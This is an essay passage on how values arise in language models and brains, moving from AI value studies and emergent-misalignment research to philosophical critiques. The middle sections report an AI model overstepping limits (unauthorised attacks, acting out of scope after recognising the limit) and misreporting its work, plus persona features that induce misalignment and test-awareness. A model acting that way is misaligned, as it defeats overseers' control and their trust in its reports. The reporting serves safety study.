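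The method found 3,307 values. The most common were helpfulness, in 23.4 per cent of conversations, and professionalism, in 22.9 per cent. Many others depended on the subject. "Healthy boundaries" came up especially often in relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events. A few values were undesirable, such as "dominance" and "amorality", and most of these appeared in about 0.01 per cent of conversations, or roughly 30 each. Huang and colleagues suspected that some users in these conversations had bypassed Claude's safeguards.

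This suggests that Claude can apply value concepts to a wide range of situations, which is more than a questionnaire can show. It is weaker evidence that the concepts guide Claude's behaviour. When Claude supported a user's values, it expressed one of the same values 20.1 per cent of the time. If a user asks for an honest review of a poem and Claude praises honesty, it might be committed to honesty or might habitually agree with users.

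Disagreements are more informative because a habit of agreeing can't explain them, although a narrow habit of refusing certain requests could. Claude strongly resisted the user's values in 3.0 per cent of the conversations (about 9,200). It expressed the same value as the user in only 1.2 per cent of these cases, and when a user wanted to deceive, it typically expressed honesty or harm prevention.

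Human reviewers agreed with the extracted values 98.8 per cent of the time, so the labels seem to fit the conversations. But Huang and colleagues acknowledge that conversations can't fully reveal underlying values and that Claude may be inclined to find helpfulness in its own responses. The study also mostly covers what Claude said, and Claude then worked on its own much less than current systems do.

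### Value concepts inside a model

Researchers can also look for value concepts in a model's internal activity, which consists of long lists of numbers. *Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026) averages the activity for responses that fit a value and subtracts the average for responses that conflict with it. If the averages were (3, 1) for honest responses and (1, 1) for dishonest ones, the difference would be (2, 0), so honesty would correspond to the direction (1, 0). Adding some of that direction to the activity while the model runs should push it towards honest responses.

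In one model, Qwen3-8B, the internal activity for the two kinds of response formed separate clusters, though some of the difference may come from wording. A model can tell the two kinds apart without preferring either, just as the swindler knows what "honest" means without being honest. A better test is to add the direction to the model's internal activity and see whether its behaviour changes.

*The Value Axis* (2026) describes a direction that encodes whether a model is on the right track with its task. "Value" here is closer to the value function of reinforcement learning than to human values, so a model could be on the right track while helping with a fraud.

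### Bad advice and villains

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that the link between a language model's concepts and its behaviour can change easily. They fine-tuned a model, or trained it further, on code with security flaws. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), the model then became broadly misaligned on open-ended questions about power, harm and social views, which were unrelated to code. Such models could still refuse directly harmful requests. Other researchers found the same effect, called emergent misalignment, when they fine-tuned Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports recommendations. A tiny addition to a model, which could only add more or less of one fixed pattern to the activity in one place, was enough to cause the effect.

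Fine-tuning a model on bad medical advice can change what it says about unrelated subjects such as power. A likely explanation is that the model has learned from human text to predict many kinds of character, and the fine-tuning makes one of them more active. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study from OpenAI, separated a model's internal activity into features that respond to different kinds of text. The feature that pushed the model furthest towards misalignment, which the researchers called the "toxic persona", responded most strongly to quotes from morally questionable characters.

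Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, extended this to four models with public weights. Fine-tuning on bad examples strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened those for safety and the assistant's identity. Strengthening single features in well-behaved models made up to 62 per cent of their answers misaligned. Adjusting features in misaligned models brought the rate of misaligned answers almost back to its original level. They also searched a million web documents for text associated with these features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

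This is good evidence for both parts of Millidge's claim. The link to ordinary web text suggests that the concepts come from prediction, although the link is stronger for villainy than for subtler concepts such as fairness. Strengthening a feature while a model runs does not train the model, so the well-behaved models must already have represented how a villain talks, and the misaligned ones must have kept what they needed to behave well. The models' behaviour therefore depended on which of their concepts were active.

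The way misalignment spreads resembles Millidge's idea that value passes from one concept to its neighbours, although the fine-tuning used examples instead of rewards. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that fine-tuned models were more misaligned on some questions than on others. The models' internal activity before fine-tuning helped to predict which questions, so what a model has learned from text seems to influence how later training generalises.

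Training can also generalise in ways developers want. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its political bias fell even in scenarios outside the training. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports training a model to have a chosen attitude to risk, then recovering that attitude from its answers to new choices. But both results concern choices between options, and Zhou and Ackerman's experiment shows that preferences expressed in such choices may not carry over to other work.

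### The model OpenAI didn't release

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to carry out long tasks with little supervision. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in the company's own tests the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorisation.

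Tests of an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, make misunderstanding of the limits less likely as a general explanation for why models exceed their authority. The UK's AI Security Institute gave the model simulated cybersecurity tasks. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that it completed an unauthorised attack through other people's software in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs it attacked simulated targets after being told that anything not listed was off limits. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was out of scope and then took it anyway, on the grounds that the action was harmless or not explicitly forbidden.

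In those last runs the model evidently recognised the limit but didn't keep to it. The institute ran the tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and noted that the model may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation. A model's written reasoning also doesn't always reveal why it acts. Even so, ignorance of the rule doesn't easily explain these runs.

Training toward a competing goal may be part of the explanation. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, GPT-6.1 Astra had improved at finishing difficult tasks, and Jain said it was hard to balance persistence against staying in scope. Like the hungry man who keeps the wallet, a model might give a limit the same weight as before but cross it because further training has made it give more weight to finishing the task. This is a guess, because OpenAI had not yet investigated what made the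 model worse.

Developers could measure how many of a model's failures come from misunderstanding its instructions. Suppose the model exceeds its scope in 30 of 100 runs. Developers could describe each of those 30 actions to a fresh copy, together with the original instructions, and ask whether the action was allowed. If the copy correctly answered no in 27 cases, misunderstanding would explain at most about three of the failures, and explaining the rules better would help little.

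OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). In safety documentation quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI rates the model as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. That makes good results harder to interpret, since a model that keeps to its limits only during tests would get the same score as one that always does.

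### From language models to children

None of these studies shows that people acquire values in the way language models do. In Millidge's account, Ruth got hugs for owning up before she had any concept of honesty. A language model usually learns the concept first, from text, and developers reward it for honest answers afterwards. It also reads far more than any child hears, and has never felt hunger or attachment to a parent. Most of its text comes from people who already have values, so it can copy those values without going through whatever produced them in people.

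The models show that human text contains enough information for a predictor to learn many value concepts, so a theory of human values need not assume those concepts are innate. To find out whether children learn them in the same way, researchers would have to follow children over several years. They could record when each child can tell a lie from a mistake, how often adults praise her for telling the truth, and when she starts to own up even though she will be worse off for it. If Millidge is right, children should understand the concept of honesty before they are honest in unfamiliar situations, and among those who understand it, praise should help predict who acts on it.

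## Philosophical criticism: what the models leave out

Even if researchers followed those children for years and confirmed Millidge's account in every detail, some philosophers and social scientists would still think that it left out much of what an AI needs to know about human values. They consider models of the predictive brain too narrow for four reasons. In their view, the models describe values without justifying them, represent people's reasons as preferences, locate in a single brain things that people hold jointly, and misdescribe what it is to be alive and to have purposes. More detailed models could answer only part of this criticism.

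### Describing values and justifying them

A complete account of how brains produce values would explain the values that appal most people as well as those they admire. Millidge's five steps, for example, can lead someone to value revenge as easily as honesty. Philosophers since David Hume have argued that facts about what people value do not by themselves establish what anyone ought to value.

In the workshop draft *Aligning AI with Human Values*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2025) argues that an AI could serve what people would want if they knew the facts and thought clearly, and still not be aligned with human values. Serving these informed preferences works for a smoker who underestimates the risk to his health, but not for Chang's example of Adam, a narcissist who always puts himself first. Adam could correct his false beliefs, remove every contradiction from his thinking and imagine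 all the consequences of his actions, and he might still put himself first. Chang concludes that preferences are a safe guide only if they already respond to human values, so anyone who wants to check an AI's alignment has to appeal to the values themselves.

Defenders of the models can reply that a description of human psychology still limits what can be required of people. Most philosophers accept that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Suppose that, under some ideal, parents should feel no more for their own children than for strangers' children. If the care system that Sarma and Hay describe produces parental attachment under every kind of upbringing, parents can't meet this ideal. They could still have a duty to pay for other children's schools, because that requires no change in their feelings.

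A description can also expose manipulation. Suppose years of adverts showing an expensive car next to happy children have convinced a man that a good father buys his family one. Once he knows where the belief came from, he may drop it. But Ruth came to value honesty in much the same way, partly because "honest" kept turning up with words like "good". Researchers could test whether a value survives when its owner learns its origin. Ruth's honesty probably would, but Adam's narcissism might too. Deciding which kinds of influence count as manipulation takes a moral judgement that the model doesn't supply.

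### Preferences and the reasons behind them

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticises what it calls the preferentist approach. This approach assumes that people act more or less to satisfy their preferences, that a rational agent maximises expected utility, and that an aligned AI satisfies the preferences of one person or of many people combined. The paper objects that preferences are not basic, because people construct them from reasons and values.

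Two editors might both prefer manuscript A to manuscript B, one because A is more original and the other because it is shorter. An AI that learned only from these identical choices could not predict that the first editor would want a long, very original manuscript and the second would not.

Reasons often involve what philosophers call thick concepts, such as "helpful" and "original", which both describe and evaluate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that these concepts are not simple features that a program can read off a situation. To judge whether an action was helpful, an observer has to work out what the person it was meant to help was trying to do, and whether the action brought them closer to doing it. Judging whether a paper is original requires comparing it with everything already known in the field.

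They suggest modelling a decision in three stages. In their example, someone must choose between staying in a democratic country where she risks severe poverty and leaving for one that offers material security but no political freedom. She first ranks the options under each concept separately, with staying first for freedom and leaving first for security. Then she tries to weigh the two concepts against each other. This may succeed in some contexts and fail in others, and where it fails she has no preference between the options. Finally, she acts on whatever ordering she has, even if it is incomplete.

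How much of this criticism counts against Bayesian models depends on the model. In active inference, a prior preference gives every outcome a probability, so any two outcomes can be compared. An agent with a single prior preference therefore prefers either freedom in poverty or security without freedom, or values them equally. Describing the two lives in more detail doesn't create the gap in preferences that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think some people have.

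The objection does not apply to Bayesian inference as a method of learning about people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves propose extending Baker and colleagues' inverse planning by running their own three stages backwards to infer a person's concepts from her decisions. Because decisions alone may reveal too little, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would use language models to get the approximate meanings of the concepts. De Font-Reaulx's network of causes and effects already includes some of a person's reasons.

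Better modelling also solves a problem with promises. Suppose a man hands his neighbour £20 on Friday. He is keeping a promise if he borrowed the money on Monday, and otherwise he is giving a gift. A reward function that scores only the present situation gives both the same score. A designer can fix this by adding a record of past promises to the description of the situation, or by using a formal language that describes whole sequences of events.

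Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest a way around Armstrong and Mindermann's result that behaviour alone isn't enough to tell a person's values from her mistakes. An AI could assume that people make reasonable use of limited time and attention, and give more weight to choices they thought about for longer. This would rule out the theory that the coffee drinker wants to be drowsy and always picks the worst option, by adding the normative assumption that people are trying to do well by their own values.

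### What an assistant owes

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that an AI system should follow norms suited to its social role rather than aim at preferences, and that everyone with a stake in that role should help negotiate the norms. A general-purpose assistant, for example, would try to meet the ideal of a good assistant.

Suppose a shopkeeper asks an AI to prepare his tax return and would prefer it to leave out his cash sales. An AI that matched his preferences would do so, while one that followed the norms of a tax adviser would find every deduction he is entitled to but decline to hide the sales. Even a perfect model of the shopkeeper's brain would not show what duties an adviser has to the tax office.

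A predictive model can represent roles, however. An AI could plan as Millidge's funeral guest does:

p(plan | situation, "I do what a good tax adviser does")

A model of a good adviser needs a standard for judging advisers, because a model of what advisers usually do would also copy their lapses, like the imitator that kept three wallets in ten. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this standard comes from agreement. But some people have little power in negotiations, and a society can agree on a role that nobody should fill, such as that of an informer who reports his neighbours. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe their paper as a critical review and a research agenda, and don't claim to have a decisive argument.

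### When no ranking settles the choice

People sometimes face choices in which neither option is better, yet the options aren't equal. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang calls these hard choices and says the options are "on a par". Options on a par differ greatly in kind, each is better in some respects, and overall they are in the same neighbourhood of value.

Suppose a woman can't say whether a career in law or in graphic design would be better for her. The law firm then raises its offer by £500 a year. If the two careers had been exactly equal, the extra £500 would make law the better choice, but she finds the choice as hard as before. A prior preference can't reproduce this. If it gave both careers a probability of 0.3 and the extra money raised law's probability to 0.301, an agent that always took the preferred option would choose law every time.

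An AI could represent her situation by giving each career a range of values instead of a single number, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest for incomplete preferences. It would then call one career better only if that career's lowest value were above the other's highest.

| Career | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 5 | 9 |
| Law with £500 more | 5.1 | 9.1 |
| Graphic design | 6 | 8 |
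| Telephone sales | 1 | 3 |

The AI can rule out telephone sales. Law and design overlap with or without the £500, so it should leave that choice to her.

The same ranges could simply mean that the AI doesn't know what she values. Chang denies that hard choices are a form of uncertainty, because they can remain when someone has all the relevant information. She argues that people may pick at random when they are uncertain, when options can't be compared, or when a concept is vague, but never in a hard choice. That seems too permissive about uncertainty, since someone who doesn't know which of two bottles contains her medicine should read the labels. Vagueness may also be the right diagnosis. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2019) use Chang's own theory of comparison but treat uncertainty about what counts as safe AI as vagueness, which developers have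 to address in design, training and deployment.

The disagreement affects what an AI should do next. If the woman lacks information, the AI should find more. Chang thinks it should hand the decision back to her. *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, reports Chang's view that people can resolve hard choices by commitment. Someone who commits herself to philosophy gains a new reason to be a philosopher and not a lawyer.

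This creates a problem for any attempt to read values from the brain. If Chang is right, a scan of the woman before she commits can't show which career is better for her, because there is no fact about that yet. In her draft, Chang adds that even a perfect prediction of someone's commitment can't replace it. She imagines a hiring committee choosing between a very productive candidate and a creative one who works well in a team. Once the committee commits to productivity, a program can give productivity more weight from then on. But a program that does this when the commitment is only assumed will rank later candidates by a priority the firm doesn't have.

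If commitments create reasons, an AI that chose for someone would leave her without the reason that her own commitment would have given her. This would be true even if, as a sceptic might say, a commitment is also an event in the brain that a good enough model could include. A model could certainly record a commitment once she had made it and update its estimate of her values. It could also recognise hard choices in advance. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a publicly funded project, led by Chang, that aims to redesign how AI systems process decisions that involve values.

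### Values that no single brain contains

A judge who is privately certain that a defendant is guilty may acquit him because the prosecution hasn't proved its case. A scan of her brain might show mostly a wish to convict. The presumption of innocence depends on rules of evidence, appeal courts and the training of lawyers, and it would remain in force even if a judge stopped believing in it. Kulveit suggests that an AI might learn more from five friends together than from one alone. That could capture some of what a scan of one brain misses, but a court also relies on rules and institutions that a group of friends with similar tastes doesn't have.

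Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, examined how alignment researchers think about values. They started from four influential papers, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept 94 that focused on value alignment. At least two team members read each paper and answered questions about it. The table shows some of the results and how often the readers agreed on each question.

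| What the papers do | Share of papers | Agreement between readers |
|---|---|---|
| Treat values as measurable | 90% | 88.8% |
| Use preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% | 85.5% |
| Use utility maximisation | 87% | 84.2% |
| Name no group of people whose values AI should follow | 91% | 80.1% |
| Neither define nor describe values | 79% | 75.1% |
| Describe values thinly, outside any social setting | 66% | 52.8% |
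| Treat values as unchanging | 53% | 51.0% |

Smart and colleagues report overall agreement of around 85 per cent, but the figures for their 15 questions average about 70 per cent. The findings about preferences and measurement are fairly secure, but the last two are not. The sample may also overstate how dominant preferences are in the field, because three of the four starting papers are about training AI with human preferences or feedback.

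Sotala, de Font-Reaulx and Millidge all say what they mean by a value, so the complaint about definitions doesn't apply to most of the brain-based proposals. The question of whose values an AI should follow is much harder for them. Worley wanted to find a person's set points in their neurons, but he had no rule for choosing the person or for combining one person's set points with another's.

Smart and colleagues recommend anthropology as an alternative. They quote David Graeber, who saw value as the way people represent the importance of their own actions to themselves in some socially recognised form. A nurse's night shift, for instance, matters to her partly because it is nursing, a practice she didn't invent. But Smart and colleagues go too far when they say that optimising for preferences commits researchers to believing that values are individual and static. A utility function can give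 great weight to other people's welfare, and a model can let that function change over time.

A defender of brain models can reply that institutions work through people. The judge acquits because she has learned the rules and expects her colleagues to follow them, and a model of many interacting brains could include both what she has learned and what she expects. It could explain why a norm persists, how it spreads and who privately rejects it. This seems right, at least as a claim about what such a model could explain.

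Explanation doesn't settle disputes, however. Suppose that ten neighbours are deciding whether to light their shared garden at night. Six of them would gain 2 each from the lights, and four would lose 4 each because they can't sleep. A vote approves the lights by six to four. Adding up gains and losses rejects them:

6 × 2 − 4 × 4 = −4

A perfect model of all ten brains could supply every number in this sum, if one person's sleep and another's pleasure can be compared on a common scale. It still wouldn't show whether the neighbours should vote, add up the numbers, or give the poor sleepers a veto. Travis LaCroix concludes that alignment is fundamentally a social problem. According to a review of his book for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, he expects more from democratic engagement, participatory research and regulation than from purely technical solutions.

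### Living things that rebuild themselves

The biological objection is about where purposes come from. Kathryn Nave, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh who was supervised by Andy Clark, makes it in her 2025 book on the free-energy principle, *A Drive to Survive*. According to Penguin Random House's description of the book, the principle turns the drive to survive into a single requirement that a living system keep showing the same "most likely" pattern of activity. According to New Books Network's *Kathryn Nave, "A Drive to Survive"*, she thinks this kind of theory, which grew out of using feedback to explain both missiles and animals, can't explain living organisms, because organisms are inherently unstable and have to keep producing themselves through metabolism.

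In the Brain Inspired interview *BI 242 Kathryn Nave* (2026), Nave describes the brain as "constantly falling apart, constantly rebuilding itself". Her alternative is constraint closure. A cell's membrane, for example, holds in the chemicals that the cell's reactions need, and those reactions make the material that repairs the membrane, so each exists only because the other does. A thermostat has no such loop. It stays undamaged if the heating fails, whereas a cell that stops working falls apart. On this view, a cell, unlike a thermostat, has something at stake in what it does.

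The requirement to keep to one likely pattern also seems to fit growth badly. A caterpillar that kept doing what caterpillars usually do would never become a butterfly. Friston's supporters can reply that the relevant pattern is the whole life cycle, which evolution has built into the species. This reply accounts for metamorphosis, but it adds to the worry that the principle is too flexible to test.

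In *What Drives the Brain?*, Chollat-Namy and Montévil (2025) raise the related objection that living systems partly lose their organisation and then reorganise in ways that nobody could have listed beforehand. A prior preference needs such a list because it is a probability distribution over a set of possible outcomes. For example, nobody in 1900 could have had a preference about who reads their emails. A modeller can let the set of outcomes grow as an agent learns, as some programs already do, but must still decide how much an existing value should apply to each new outcome.

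These objections would matter a great deal to anyone who wanted to build an AI with purposes of its own. Nave thinks it almost impossible to build an organism part by part, as engineers build machines, because all its parts depend on one another from the start. Kiefer also denies that digital agents value anything, though he bases this on physical fluctuation. A more detailed simulation of a cell wouldn't help, since the computer keeps running whether the simulated membrane holds or breaks.

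The objection is weaker when the aim is only to describe what people value. A model doesn't have to be alive to predict that Miriam wants to avoid the flu. Self-maintenance also explains few particular values. A hunger striker, for example, risks the survival that metabolism is supposed to make valuable. Nave suggests that organisms come to recognise a reality beyond their own needs because their ways of surviving depend on others and conflict with them. This could be the beginning of an account of fairness, but it is far from explaining why someone would starve for a cause.

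### Alexander and his alternatives

In *The psychology of ultimate values*, Rigoli (2021) tries to explain how people come to hold values they may even die for. His Bayesian theory covers society, morality and the meaning people find in life, so it is a good test of how broadly such models can apply.

Rigoli arranges values in a hierarchy. Basic values are experiences that feel good or bad from birth, such as eating, pain, company and being admired. Contextual values are actions that lead to basic values in a particular setting. Ultimate values are general rules or goals, such as "do not lie" or "get a PhD", that lead to basic values in many settings. He thinks the brain selects an ultimate value because it is a good means to basic ones, but then pursues it as an end in itself. Following one rule everywhere is also much easier than working out the best action each time.

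His main example is Alexander the Great, who supposedly said that if he were not Alexander he would be the philosopher Diogenes. Rigoli imagines him choosing between conquest, philosophy and luxury, and assigns a probability of reward to what each would have him do in three places:

| | Conquest | Philosophy | Luxury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battlefield | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Palace | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
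| Marketplace | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Alexander's brain takes reward as given and asks which ultimate value makes it most likely. If he expects to be in each place equally often and finds the three lives equally attractive to begin with, Bayes' rule gives

p(conquest | reward) = 0.73/(0.73 + 0.37 + 0.37) = 0.5

and 0.25 for each of the others. He chooses conquest and pursues it everywhere, even in the palace, where luxury would be more rewarding. Rigoli himself gives the results as 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. His table can produce those numbers only if Alexander already found some of the lives more attractive than others, so part of the choice comes from a starting preference that the theory leaves unexplained.

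The more clearly one value wins out over the others, the more vigorously a person pursues it. Mood depends instead on how much reward the person expects from that value. This explains how a religious man can be miserable and still devote himself wholeheartedly to suffering for his sins, since every alternative seems even worse to him.

Rigoli explains temptation by adding cues. When Alexander sees the palace, the thought of drinking there becomes vivid and luxury is supposed to win. With Rigoli's numbers it doesn't. He gives the palace cue a probability of 0.9 in the palace and 0.2 in each of the other places. If the lives and places start out equal, the scores are

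conquest: 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.72

luxury: 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.64

Luxury would win if the cue's probability elsewhere were 0.1 instead of 0.2. So the mechanism can work, but the example doesn't show it, and Rigoli reports no data from real people.

The model records why someone holds a value, so it preserves some of the reasons that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say a list of preferences leaves out. It cannot represent Chang's hard choices, in which a small improvement to one option does not make it the better one. Philosophy and luxury are tied in the table, and a tiny increase in how rewarding Alexander found one conversation in the marketplace would put philosophy ahead.

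In Rigoli's theory, other people teach Alexander which lives are possible, and their admiration or contempt is itself a basic value. Rigoli uses these social influences to combine two older theories. Karl Marx thought that a ruling class's ethical ideals disguise its economic interests, whereas Max Weber thought that such ideals shape society in their own right. On Rigoli's account, a rich man may come to believe in free trade because it benefits him, without knowing that this is the reason, and later make sacrifices for it. Rigoli also predicts that people in fast-changing societies will be less certain of their ultimate values, because the means to basic values keep changing too. This prediction could be tested, although he says he has not worked out exactly how people learn the model from one another.

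The theory is weakest on justification. Rigoli lists the pleasure of seeing enemy soldiers afraid among the basic values that favour conquest. His general theory allows that other people's pain can count as a basic value too, but it affects Alexander's choice only to the extent that it troubles him. Rigoli also suggests that people in rich countries might do better with more "spiritual" ultimate values than with economic enrichment. By "better" he means better at producing basic values, which conquest also did very well for Alexander.

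### What more detail could fix

Rigoli suggests improving his theory by separating the basic values, which the current version reduces to reward and punishment. A modeller could also replace single numbers with ranges, so that Alexander's brain could register a hard choice between philosophy and luxury. The modeller could add Diogenes, the soldiers and the people of the conquered cities as agents with their own models, which would show how admiration for conquerors spreads and what sustains it. The theory could also let Alexander's needs change as he aged and his body rebuilt itself. These changes would answer much of the complaint that the models ignore reasons, institutions and biology.

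None of it would show that Alexander should have stayed at home. A model that included everyone he conquered could predict their suffering accurately, but someone would still have to decide how much that suffering counted against his glory. A model also could not determine who has the authority to make that judgement, commit Alexander to philosophy on his behalf, or give a computer something to lose if he chose badly.
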